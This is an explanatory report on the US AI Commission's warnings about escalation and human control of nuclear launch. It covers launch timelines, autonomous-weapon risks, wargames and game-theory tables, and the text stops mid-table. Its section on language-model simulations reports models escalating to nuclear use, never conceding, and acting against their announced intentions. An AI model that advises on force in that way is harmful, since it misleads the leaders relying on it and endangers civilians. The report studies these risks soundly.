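# The US National Security Commission on AI on Escalation and Nuclear Command and Control

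## What was the Commission, and how does a US nuclear launch decision work?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what artificial intelligence would mean for national defense. It had 15 members, worked from 2019 to 2021 and published its final report in March 2021. Most of the report concerns research funding, skilled workers, microchips and competition with China. In Chapter 4, the Commission warned that AI-enabled weapons could accidentally widen a war, and it asked the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The effect of that request depends on how a launch decision works today and how much of the process is already automated.

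### The Commission, 2018 to 2021

President Donald Trump signed the law that created the Commission on August 13, 2018. The law was the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, part of a yearly series in which Congress sets military policy. The American Institute of Physics named Representative Elise Stefanik of New York as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Section 1051 gave the Commission a wide brief, covering competitiveness, research, the workforce, ethics and data standards. Under the risks of military AI, Congress listed "escalation dynamics" alongside the laws of war.

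Escalation means that a conflict becomes wider or more violent. Governments often escalate on purpose, but in *inadvertent escalation* a conflict grows although neither side decided that it should. For example, the US satellite network Advanced Extremely High Frequency carries communications for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack it only to disrupt a conventional campaign, and the US government might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one.

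Congress and the executive branch nominated the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists several commissioners from the technology industry, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Such a group had more reason to favor military AI than to exaggerate its dangers, and the final report urges the Pentagon to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. The commissioners reached consensus on the whole report, including its warnings.

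The Commission started with little money and time. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), a trade-press article on the appointments, opened by answering "Probably not." The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), a draft of the next year's defense act, included an extension, and the Commission lasted until October 1, 2021.

In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners explain that they gave advice throughout their work because the technology was moving too fast to wait until the end. They issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two further quarterly memorandums and a set of papers on COVID-19. By January 2021, the chapter on autonomous weapons had its final title in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021). Much of this happened in public, partly because the Electronic Privacy Information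 Center, an advocacy group, sued for access. In *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), a federal judge ruled for the group on its claims under the law that opens federal advisory committees to public view.

The Commission could only make recommendations, which could take effect if Congress wrote them into law, a department adopted them as policy, or diplomats negotiated them with other governments. Before the final report came out, Congress had already put several of the Commission's earlier proposals into the defense act for fiscal 2021, and agencies had adopted others. Diplomacy is harder because it depends on other governments. A president can announce a US policy on nuclear weapons alone, but the Commission also wanted matching commitments from Russia and China.

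Chapter 4 also lacks a "Blueprint for Action", the supplement in which the Commission set out concrete steps for departments and, in places, draft legislation. The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists a blueprint for each of the other 15 chapters. After publication, the commissioners and staff had about six months left to promote their proposals. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, they meant to concentrate on the next defense authorization act. When the Commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit with no official standing, to carry on its work.

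### From a missile launch to a launch order

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform the president and carry orders to nuclear forces. By one estimate in the *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, NC3 has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

The possibility of a surprise Russian attack with intercontinental missiles shaped the whole US launch process. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, follows the response from the first satellite signal to the firing of US missiles. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) is an earlier account by Bruce Blair, co-founder of Global Zero, a movement against nuclear weapons. *Is Launch Under Attack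 Feasible?* (Lewis), an illustrated timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a shorter estimate of the president's time to decide. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority gives the missiles' flight time and a longer estimate of the decision time.

| Step | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
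| Warning crews give a first assessment | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| The president decides | Under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| | 6 minutes or less | Blair |
| | 2 to 3 minutes at best | Lewis |
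| The Pentagon sends the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| Crews fire land-based missiles | About 2 minutes after receiving the order | Knight-Boyle |
| Submarines are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after receiving the order | Knight-Boyle |
| Incoming warheads arrive | About 30 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |

The first warning comes from infrared sensors on satellites, which pick up the heat of a large rocket engine. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Blair wrote that these teams have to assess some event every day, often a missile test or a civilian launch.

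Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts supply the second check. The military calls the pairing *dual phenomenology*, meaning that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should both register an attack. A fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way. But a third of the missiles' flight is over before the radars can confirm anything, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure may act before then. Military planners have faced the same trade-off with shorter-range attacks. The Nautilus Institute (2026) concluded from a redacted Strategic Command instruction that US doctrine for warning within a region accepts possible false warnings in exchange for earlier alerts.

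Meanwhile, officers assemble a conference call. In most situations, it starts with lower-ranking officers, and the president joins only after more senior people have looked at the evidence. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer or the head of Strategic Command would probably bring the president in immediately. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff should also be on the line, but they may not be. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, key advisers often could not be reached in time, and sometimes the president had only the head of Strategic Command to talk to.

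The president chooses from options that planners have written and lawyers have reviewed in advance. A military aide carries them in the briefcase known as the "football." A former aide compared the simplified list of options to a breakfast menu. Strategic Command can design a new option on request, but Blair estimated that this takes hours to days, so in a thirty-minute emergency the president would in practice have to choose between a prepared strike and waiting.

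The time the president has to decide is the least certain number in the sequence. If radar confirmation comes at minute 10 and the land-based missiles need up to five minutes to receive the order and leave their silos, about 15 minutes remain. The call, the briefing, the move to a secure place and some margin for error must fit within that time. The three estimates in the table differ mainly in how much time they subtract for these needs. Blair's six minutes describes a high-threat situation, while Lewis allows for the time needed to rule out a false alarm. All three estimates give the president less than 15 minutes. The sources also draw on each other (Knight-Boyle takes the two-minute firing time from Blair's work), so their agreement on some steps is weaker evidence than it looks. A missile from a submarine close to the US coast could arrive in half the flight time assumed here.

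Once the president has chosen a strike plan, he proves his identity with a code printed on a card, the "biscuit." The Pentagon turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their safes, enter the plan's number into a computer and turn their keys together. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. No one can recall a missile after launch.

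The United States can launch before incoming warheads land, but it does not have to. This option, called *launch under attack*, is mainly meant to save the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations. US submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait to see what had happened and retaliate later. Critics doubt that the president would feel free to wait. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." Defenders of prompt launch, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that the president can always choose to delay, and that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. Neither side can prove its case because no president has yet faced such an emergency.

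The vulnerable silos also matter before any launch because they weaken *crisis stability*, a condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first. When a country must use its weapons or lose them, each government can fear that the other is about to fire and conclude that waiting is riskier than striking first. Shorter or less reliable warning also weakens crisis stability.

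### Who decides, and what machines already did

Under a policy called *sole authority*, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He does not have to wait for an attack, because the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

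Presidents have sometimes delegated launch authority to other people. During the Cold War, they gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach Washington. The last formal arrangement of this kind, which seems to have ended in 1992, let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons under strict conditions to defend US or Canadian territory. Submarine crews could physically launch without codes from above until 1997.

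Machines played a large part in this process long before modern machine learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data. Sensors detect the heat of a launch and send the data on automatically. Computers combine satellite and radar data to estimate where the missiles came from and where they will land. Computers also load the targets for US missiles. The land-based ones normally point at the open ocean, and Blair compares switching them to a stored wartime target with changing a television channel. Between these steps, people judge the warning, advise the president, make the decision, authenticate the order and turn the keys.

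Having a *human in the loop* means that a system cannot complete a given step unless a person acts. The term is vague unless the step is specified. A launch crew is in the loop for firing, because no missile leaves the silo until enough officers turn their keys. Nobody is in the loop when a satellite reports a plume of heat, although that report may start the whole sequence. Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop may mean the president's decision, the crew's keys, or every stage from the first signal onward, and these promises forbid very different things.

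An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, such as a sentry gun that identifies an intruder and fires by itself. A US land-based missile steers itself in flight but is not autonomous in this sense, because people choose its target and order the launch. Most of Chapter 4 concerns autonomous weapons, not nuclear ones.

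The short time a president has to decide also creates pressure to give software a larger role. An Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study of presidential decision time suggested new sensors, better use of the data existing sensors collect, and better tools for presenting critical information to a president during a nuclear crisis. All of these would change the information the president sees before deciding, but leave the decision to him.

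## How did the report say AI could cause unintended escalation, and does the evidence agree?

The Commission warned about escalation in one paragraph of Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners expected properly designed and tested AI weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits, but thought that the "unchecked global use" of such weapons could cause unintended escalation and weaken crisis stability. The paragraph names four causes but cites no study, wargame or incident for them. The chapter also describes a related pressure earlier. Researchers had begun to look for evidence before 2021 and have produced much more since, almost all of it from simulated crises.

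### How a conflict could widen by accident

The simplest cause is an AI system that fails to perform as intended. Nobody can be sure what a machine-learning system will do in a situation unlike the examples it learned from. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, describes how a targeting algorithm trained in one environment and used in another will give wrong answers with high confidence, and operators cannot reliably catch the errors as they happen. An enemy can also cause failures, for example by feeding the system false data. If a failure leads to a strike on an unintended target, the government on the receiving end still sees it as an attack.

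Opposing systems can also interact in ways that nobody has tested. A military can test a weapon against its own equipment and its best guess about the enemy's, but not against the enemy's real software, which is secret and may change with the next update. Two systems that each work correctly alone may therefore behave unpredictably together. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews the fear that this could bring "flash wars," a term that recalls the stock market's flash crashes, in which trading programs trigger one another and prices collapse within minutes.

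The Commission's list also includes signals that machines or humans misread. Governments in a crisis communicate partly through their forces, by moving a ship closer, putting aircraft on alert or firing a warning shot. Software that sorts objects into threats and non-threats may have no category for a warning shot. People can misread machines too. When an uncrewed boat swerves toward a warship, the captain does not know whether someone ordered the turn, the boat's software initiated it or the steering broke. Misreadings can happen even when nothing malfunctions, because one side may act deliberately without foreseeing how the other will interpret it.

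Finally, the commissioners expected AI to speed up and automate warfare "across the board," which would leave less time and space to de-escalate. De-escalation mostly consists of slow human acts, such as a phone call, an order to hold fire or a message through a third country. A faster pace may not start a conflict, but it makes escalation from any of the other causes harder to stop. Faster conventional fighting would put commanders far below the president under the kind of time pressure he would face in a missile attack.

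The chapter's remarks on Russia and China add a reason governments might accept these dangers. If winning battles comes to depend on AI, and the underlying software is cheap and public, states may rush to field untested systems. They may also prefer designs that react faster, which leaves people less time to oversee each attack. When one state rushes, its rivals have a reason to rush too. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported for Reuters that the commissioner from Microsoft raised this problem at a public meeting that January.

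The causes can combine. Suppose two rival countries, North and South, keep uncrewed patrol boats around a disputed reef, and both have programmed their boats only for defense.

1. A North boat drifts close to a South boat. The South boat switches on a targeting radar, as it does for anything that near.
2. The North boat's software treats a targeting radar as the start of an attack. It jams the radar and moves closer to make the jamming stronger.
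3. The South boat detects jamming and a fast approach, a combination that its designers associated with an attack, and it fires.
4. A North battery on shore, set to answer any launch, hits the place the shot came from. A South coast guard ship with a crew on board is next to it.

Perhaps forty seconds have passed, and nothing has malfunctioned. Each country had tested its own boats, and they worked. The fight began with jamming according to South's records and with a targeting radar according to North's. Both records are accurate, so each government has good reason to blame the other. If the South boat had needed a person's approval to fire, an officer might have recognized a drifting boat. But a country that adds this delay risks losing its boats to a rival that doesn't.

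### The four judgments

Before the warning, the Commission gave four judgments on autonomous weapons, which limit what it was willing to recommend:

1. Properly designed and tested AI-enabled and autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable weapons of this kind and uses them lawfully.
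3. There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

The case for the first judgment rests largely on accuracy. According to a study that NSCAI cited, misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. The commissioners hoped that software would make fewer such mistakes, and Robert Work, the vice chair, called it a "moral imperative" to at least pursue that hypothesis. Better accuracy would spare civilians but would not remove the danger of escalation, since a weapon can hit the right target and still provoke an unexpected response.

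The Commission considered an attack authorized by a human if a person had approved the target or group of targets, even if the remaining steps ran automatically. That person would stay accountable for the result. The commissioners thought that requiring approval for every step was unrealistic and might push commanders toward cruder, unguided weapons. They wanted more frequent human checks in a city than in a predictable, thinly populated environment such as the deep sea or space. This makes sense for protecting civilians but is a poor guide to escalation, because missile submarines hide underwater and the satellites that warn of nuclear attack are in space.

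To support its second judgment, the Commission cited the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, legal reviews of new weapons and the lawyers who advise commanders in the field. Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to the directive. The Commission added that Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in combat in Syria, and that a Chinese company advertised an exported drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. This evidence justifies some suspicion of both countries, but they may have rules they haven't published, and a government that is losing a war may not follow even good published rules.

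The commissioners gave three reasons for rejecting a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. First, governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and a loose one might cover weapons that the United States already used. Second, a ban would be hard to verify, because a state would have to let foreign inspectors read its code at short notice to prove that a weapon was not autonomous, and few governments would allow that. Third, they thought a ban would be against US interests. They expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty, so a ban would mainly constrain countries that keep their word. It might also divide US allies, whose forces would find it harder to fight together if some had given up weapons that others kept. As of March 2021, no country with a mutual defense agreement with the United States had backed a ban.

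Supporters of new rules dispute all three. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a reply published the same month, notes that the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) already share a basic understanding of what an autonomous weapon is. The ICRC wanted limits on the types of autonomous weapon and on where militaries use them, with people able to supervise them and switch them off, and it had made similar suggestions to the Commission. Limits on use are easier to define than a class of banned weapons, but no easier to verify. In July 2021, *Areas of Alignment*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, argued that a majority of the states in the UN talks saw a need for a new treaty. The talks work by consensus, so that majority did not settle the matter.

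Verification is the Commission's strongest objection to a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons, but in the same chapter the commissioners asked Russia and China for promises about nuclear launch that they admitted nobody could verify. The reason may be that the United States could promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch without giving up anything it wanted, which was not true of the ban. The Commission left room to regulate specific technologies later, if other states could check compliance.

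### Speed in one chapter, restraint in the next

Chapter 3 of the NSCAI report, *AI and Warfare*, complained that the Pentagon was adopting AI "without urgency" and asked senior leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" when pursuing new technology. The January 2021 draft described future wars in which speed would be especially important and AI would shorten the time needed to find and attack a target. The executive summary called it "an invitation to disaster" to face adversaries operating at machine speed without AI. The Commission was therefore recommending part of what it described in Chapter 4 as a danger. Journalists noticed the emphasis on speed first, and FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* said the main message was that the government needed AI in the field quickly.

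Michael Klare, a longtime writer on arms control, thought the warning was out of step with the rest of the report, since he saw battlefield decision-making as the one area in which the Commission worried about rapid weaponization (Klare 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). He wrote that arms control experts met representatives of the Commission in November 2020 and told them that heavy reliance on AI-enabled command systems could lead to early and unintended nuclear use. By his account, all of their recommendations entered the final report in some form. This is good evidence that the experts influenced the report, although the chapter's notes also cite other sources for some of the same ideas.

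In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, Klare argued that the report as a whole would fuel an arms race in emerging technology. He asked members of Congress, before funding that race, to question whether AI would really decide future battles. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons, had already made a similar complaint about the draft. She told Reuters that the Commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races."

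Sympathetic readers saw the same tension. Four days after the report was published, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, held a discussion about it (*Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that European and activist contacts had read the report as strongly in favor of autonomous weapons. She thought they had partly misread it. Much of the Commission's urgency concerned data, training and office software, where mistakes are rarely deadly. Toner wanted far more caution with systems whose mistakes could kill people. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania called the recommendations in Chapter 4 "responsible and realistic." He and the moderator, Paul Scharre, disclosed that they had advised the Commission.

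The Commission argued that testing and human accountability make speed safe. Chapter 7 of its report covers how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commissioners saw testing as a way to speed adoption as well as a check on it, because commanders will not use systems that behave unpredictably and Congress will not fund them.

Testing and accountability address some of the causes better than others. Good testing should reduce the number of US weapons that fail to perform as intended, but it cannot show how those weapons will interact with secret Russian or Chinese systems. It also does not slow the pace of combat, since a thoroughly tested weapon that reacts in seconds still leaves people only seconds to intervene. Accountability determines who is responsible after an attack, but it does not give anyone more time to stop one. The testing methods were also unfinished. In its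 January draft, NSCAI listed the amount and type of testing needed for an acceptable level of risk as an open research problem.

Toner's reading partly resolves the contradiction, because a country can modernize its databases without shortening anyone's time to think. But Chapter 3 also called for faster targeting. The commissioners weighed two risks and judged it more dangerous to be slower than an adversary. If they were wrong about how fast Russia and China were moving, their advice would add to the pressure they warned about.

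### A wargame with human players

The best evidence available to the Commission came from RAND, a nonprofit research institution that does much of its work for the US military. In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues there published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They had run a wargame, an exercise in which people play the governments and commanders in an invented conflict. The players had forces that included crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

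In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* (2021), an article from the security industry association ASIS, adds that this happened occasionally and that the consequences included simulated deaths. The wargame therefore supports the Commission's claim about pace more directly than its other claims. It also bears on misread signals, because players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. Chapter 4 does not mention this reason. A commander might switch a fleet to automatic fire as a threat, hoping never to use it, and so make an accidental shot more likely.

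Wong and colleagues also warned that a crisis becomes less stable if each side expects an advantage from using autonomous weapons early and heavily, because each then has a reason to move first. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between states, particularly attempts to calm a crisis. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the researchers called their work exploratory. A wargame can show that a path to escalation exists and seems plausible to the players, but not how often real crises would follow it. Players also know that nobody will die, and they tend to act more readily than real leaders.

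### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, most new experiments have replaced human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models produce text, including advice, whereas Chapter 4 mainly concerns weapons that choose targets. The experiments are still relevant because defense ministries have begun using language models for analysis and planning, and a leader might act on the models' recommendations.

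Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes its design. Eight "nation agents," each a language model playing an invented country with its own history, took part in a 14-day simulation. Each simulation began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the agents chose among 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. The team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2.

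All five models escalated at the start, some built up arms against one another, and the researchers found no pattern that reliably predicted sudden escalations. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. Even rare violent actions would matter if a government relied on such a system in many crises. The five models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about how to test for escalation than about current AI.

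In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis scenario, with no nuclear options. Most of this research lacks such a human comparison. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also took little account of differences between opponents, which is relevant to the danger of misread signals.

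Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test. Three models released in 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ran from surrender to full strategic nuclear war, which scored 1,000, the highest value on Payne's scale.

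| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strike | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures show how often each model reached or exceeded a given level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for battlefield targets, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. The percentages are rough because each model made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself. Gemini's 7 percent represents a single game.

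Payne included a rule that imitates systems failing to perform as intended. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model about the accident. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because of this rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. An accident of the same size early in a crisis would have done far less damage, so failures and deliberate escalation can make each other worse. The result partly reflects Payne's design, since his accidents could only escalate a crisis.

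The models also misread each other's signals. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The models often gave each other reason for confusion, since their actions matched their announced intentions about 70 percent of the time on average, and Gemini's only half the time.

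Deadlines had the largest effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, and the model used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne cautions that he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the difference. The experiment shows how a model behaves when it is about to lose, which is not quite the Commission's problem of pace. A deadline on turn twelve makes a coming defeat final, but it does not shorten the time available to think about any one move.

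Payne gave the models eight ways to concede, from a minor gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of choices. If a model like these advised a president, it might leave out the options that end crises.

### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked a narrower question on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model advised and how threatening the situation sounded. Eight models from US and Chinese companies answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to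 threaten or use nuclear force.

The Chinese model ERNIE picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23 percent, the highest. Nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of answers, and it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 percent. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, which measured the highest escalation reached in a long contest with an opponent rather than a single recommendation in one scenario.

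The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers put the same escalation question to the same model five times, with the answers in a different order each time, all five responses agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts, and at least four agreed for 67 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. The inconsistency bears on the Commission's worry about systems that do not perform as intended, since an official who asks once cannot know whether the model would give the same answer again. But these questions have no correct answer, and the study did not put them to human experts, who might also be inconsistent.

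League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, doubt that AI models are the main cause of escalation. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third version, they told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

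On this evidence, part of the escalation in earlier studies may come from games that give players an aim and a list of violent options. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and said they could not separate the possible explanations. Others blame the models' training data, which may contain far more writing about threats and deterrence than about compromise. If instructions cause the escalation, officials can write better ones, but governments in a real crisis have aims, and an AI adviser would presumably know them.

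More runs will not correct a biased model. League and Dawson compare such a model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. Researchers would need something outside the models to check the results against, but no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about a crisis. In the analysts' Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

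The language-model studies also leave out most of what worried the Commission about weapons. None of them connects two opposing defense systems and lets them react to each other in seconds, as in the patrol boat example. Of the causes the Commission named, untested interaction between real systems therefore has the least experimental support, though it may be the hardest to prevent. Militaries could study it with their own systems, but a realistic test would also need the other side's software.

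### Real accidents

Automated weapons have hit the wrong targets. RAND cited past cases of autonomous systems striking friendly forces or civilians, and suggested studying them for clues about more advanced systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated US Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These accidents fit the Commission's description of systems that fail to perform as intended, and Russia's ground robots in Syria fit its concern about militaries fielding weapons before they are ready.

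Neither case involved escalation. The airmen killed in 2003 belonged to the same coalition as the Patriot crews, so their governments could investigate together and had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack. To match the Commission's warning fully, an incident would need automated systems on at least one side, an unintended attack, and a rival government that responded with more force because it misunderstood what had happened.

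## What did the report ask for on nuclear launch, and does its argument hold?

A nuclear launch that no person had ordered would be the worst accident of all, and the Commission put its recommendation on preventing one ahead of the other four in Chapter 4. The commissioners wanted the US government to:

1. state clearly and publicly that the decision to authorize nuclear use "must only be made by humans," which rules out AI and autonomous systems;
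2. repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic public statement of nuclear policy;
3. press Russia, China and the other states with nuclear weapons to make similar statements;
4. mount a "strong international pressure campaign" to condemn Russia and China if neither would agree.

The commission did not say what to do if only one of the two countries agreed, which is roughly what happened later. NSCAI summarized the recommendation on its website without the threat of condemnation, so people who read only the summary saw a friendlier proposal.

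### An existing policy, restated

The commissioners saw their recommendation as existing policy. They quoted a 2020 Pentagon handbook, under which a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States," and wanted the government to highlight that policy. But the handbook's wording rules out machines only by implication. A president could in theory authorize a response in advance and leave software to set it off, much as Cold War presidents gave some commanders advance permission. The Commission closed most of this gap by naming AI, but it did not specify when the human decision must be made.

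In an endnote, the commissioners added that AI *should* assist with some parts of nuclear command and control. Their examples were early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, which could confirm or rule out a detection by a single sensor. The proposed rule therefore covers only the authorization of an attack. The commissioners did not say whether software may draft strike options or recommend one to the president.

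The commissioners thought Americans widely accepted the rule that only humans may authorize a nuclear launch, but they were unsure about Russia and China. In Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, Chinese participants had hesitated to say that China would make the same commitment. On Russia, the commissioners cited public reports of a "dead hand" system that automated launch authorization. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz write that the system instead passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it lost contact with the Soviet leaders. If they are right, Russia could keep such a system and still commit to the rule.

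The recommendation hardly changed between the draft and the final report. According to Klare, the Commission released the draft at the beginning of January 2021 for a last round of public comment and discussed it at a meeting on January 25. The Commission later corrected one verb and removed one comma in the nuclear passage, and left the endnotes unchanged. It edited other parts of the chapter more. It fixed a mismatch in the draft, which had announced "four" recommendations but listed five, and it changed a statement that a ban on autonomous weapons was "not" in the US interest to "not currently."

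The commissioners had therefore settled the nuclear wording before the public saw it. This timing fits Klare's account of arms control experts advising the Commission in November 2020, though it doesn't show who wrote the passage. The armed forces were also unlikely to resist the idea much. Breaking Defense (2019), covering the Commission's interim report, noted that some commanders were publicly reluctant to trust AI, especially with anything nuclear.

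### Can a promise help if nobody can check it?

The commissioners admitted that other states could not verify these promises. A Russian inspector could watch American officers turn their keys in an exercise and still not know whether a program elsewhere could send the launch order. The commissioners still thought that joint promises could be stabilizing, because the states faced "a classic prisoner's dilemma." If countries were confident that their rivals were not building command systems that might start a nuclear war by mistake, they would have less reason to build such systems themselves.

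In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by taking the harmful option, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if neither took it. Suppose North and South, the two countries with the patrol boats, also have nuclear weapons, and each can either keep people in charge of launch or automate it. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, and North's score comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | South keeps people in charge | South automates |
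|---|---|---|
| North keeps people in charge | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| North automates | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If only one country automates, it scores 5 because it can react faster or make more frightening threats, and its rival scores 0. If both automate, neither has an advantage, and either system might fire by mistake.

Suppose South promises to keep people in charge. If North believes the promise, it scores 4 by doing the same and 5 by automating, so it automates. If North thinks South is lying, it expects to score 0 by keeping people in charge and 2 by automating, so it automates again. Trust reduces the gain from automating from 2 points to 1, so North does have "less incentive," as the commissioners wrote. But automating is still the better choice for both North and South, so a promise alone changes neither side's decision.

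Now suppose a country automating alone scores 3 instead of 5, because its leaders worry that the system will launch by mistake and provoke retaliation.

| Assurance game | South keeps people in charge | South automates |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps people in charge | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| North automates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

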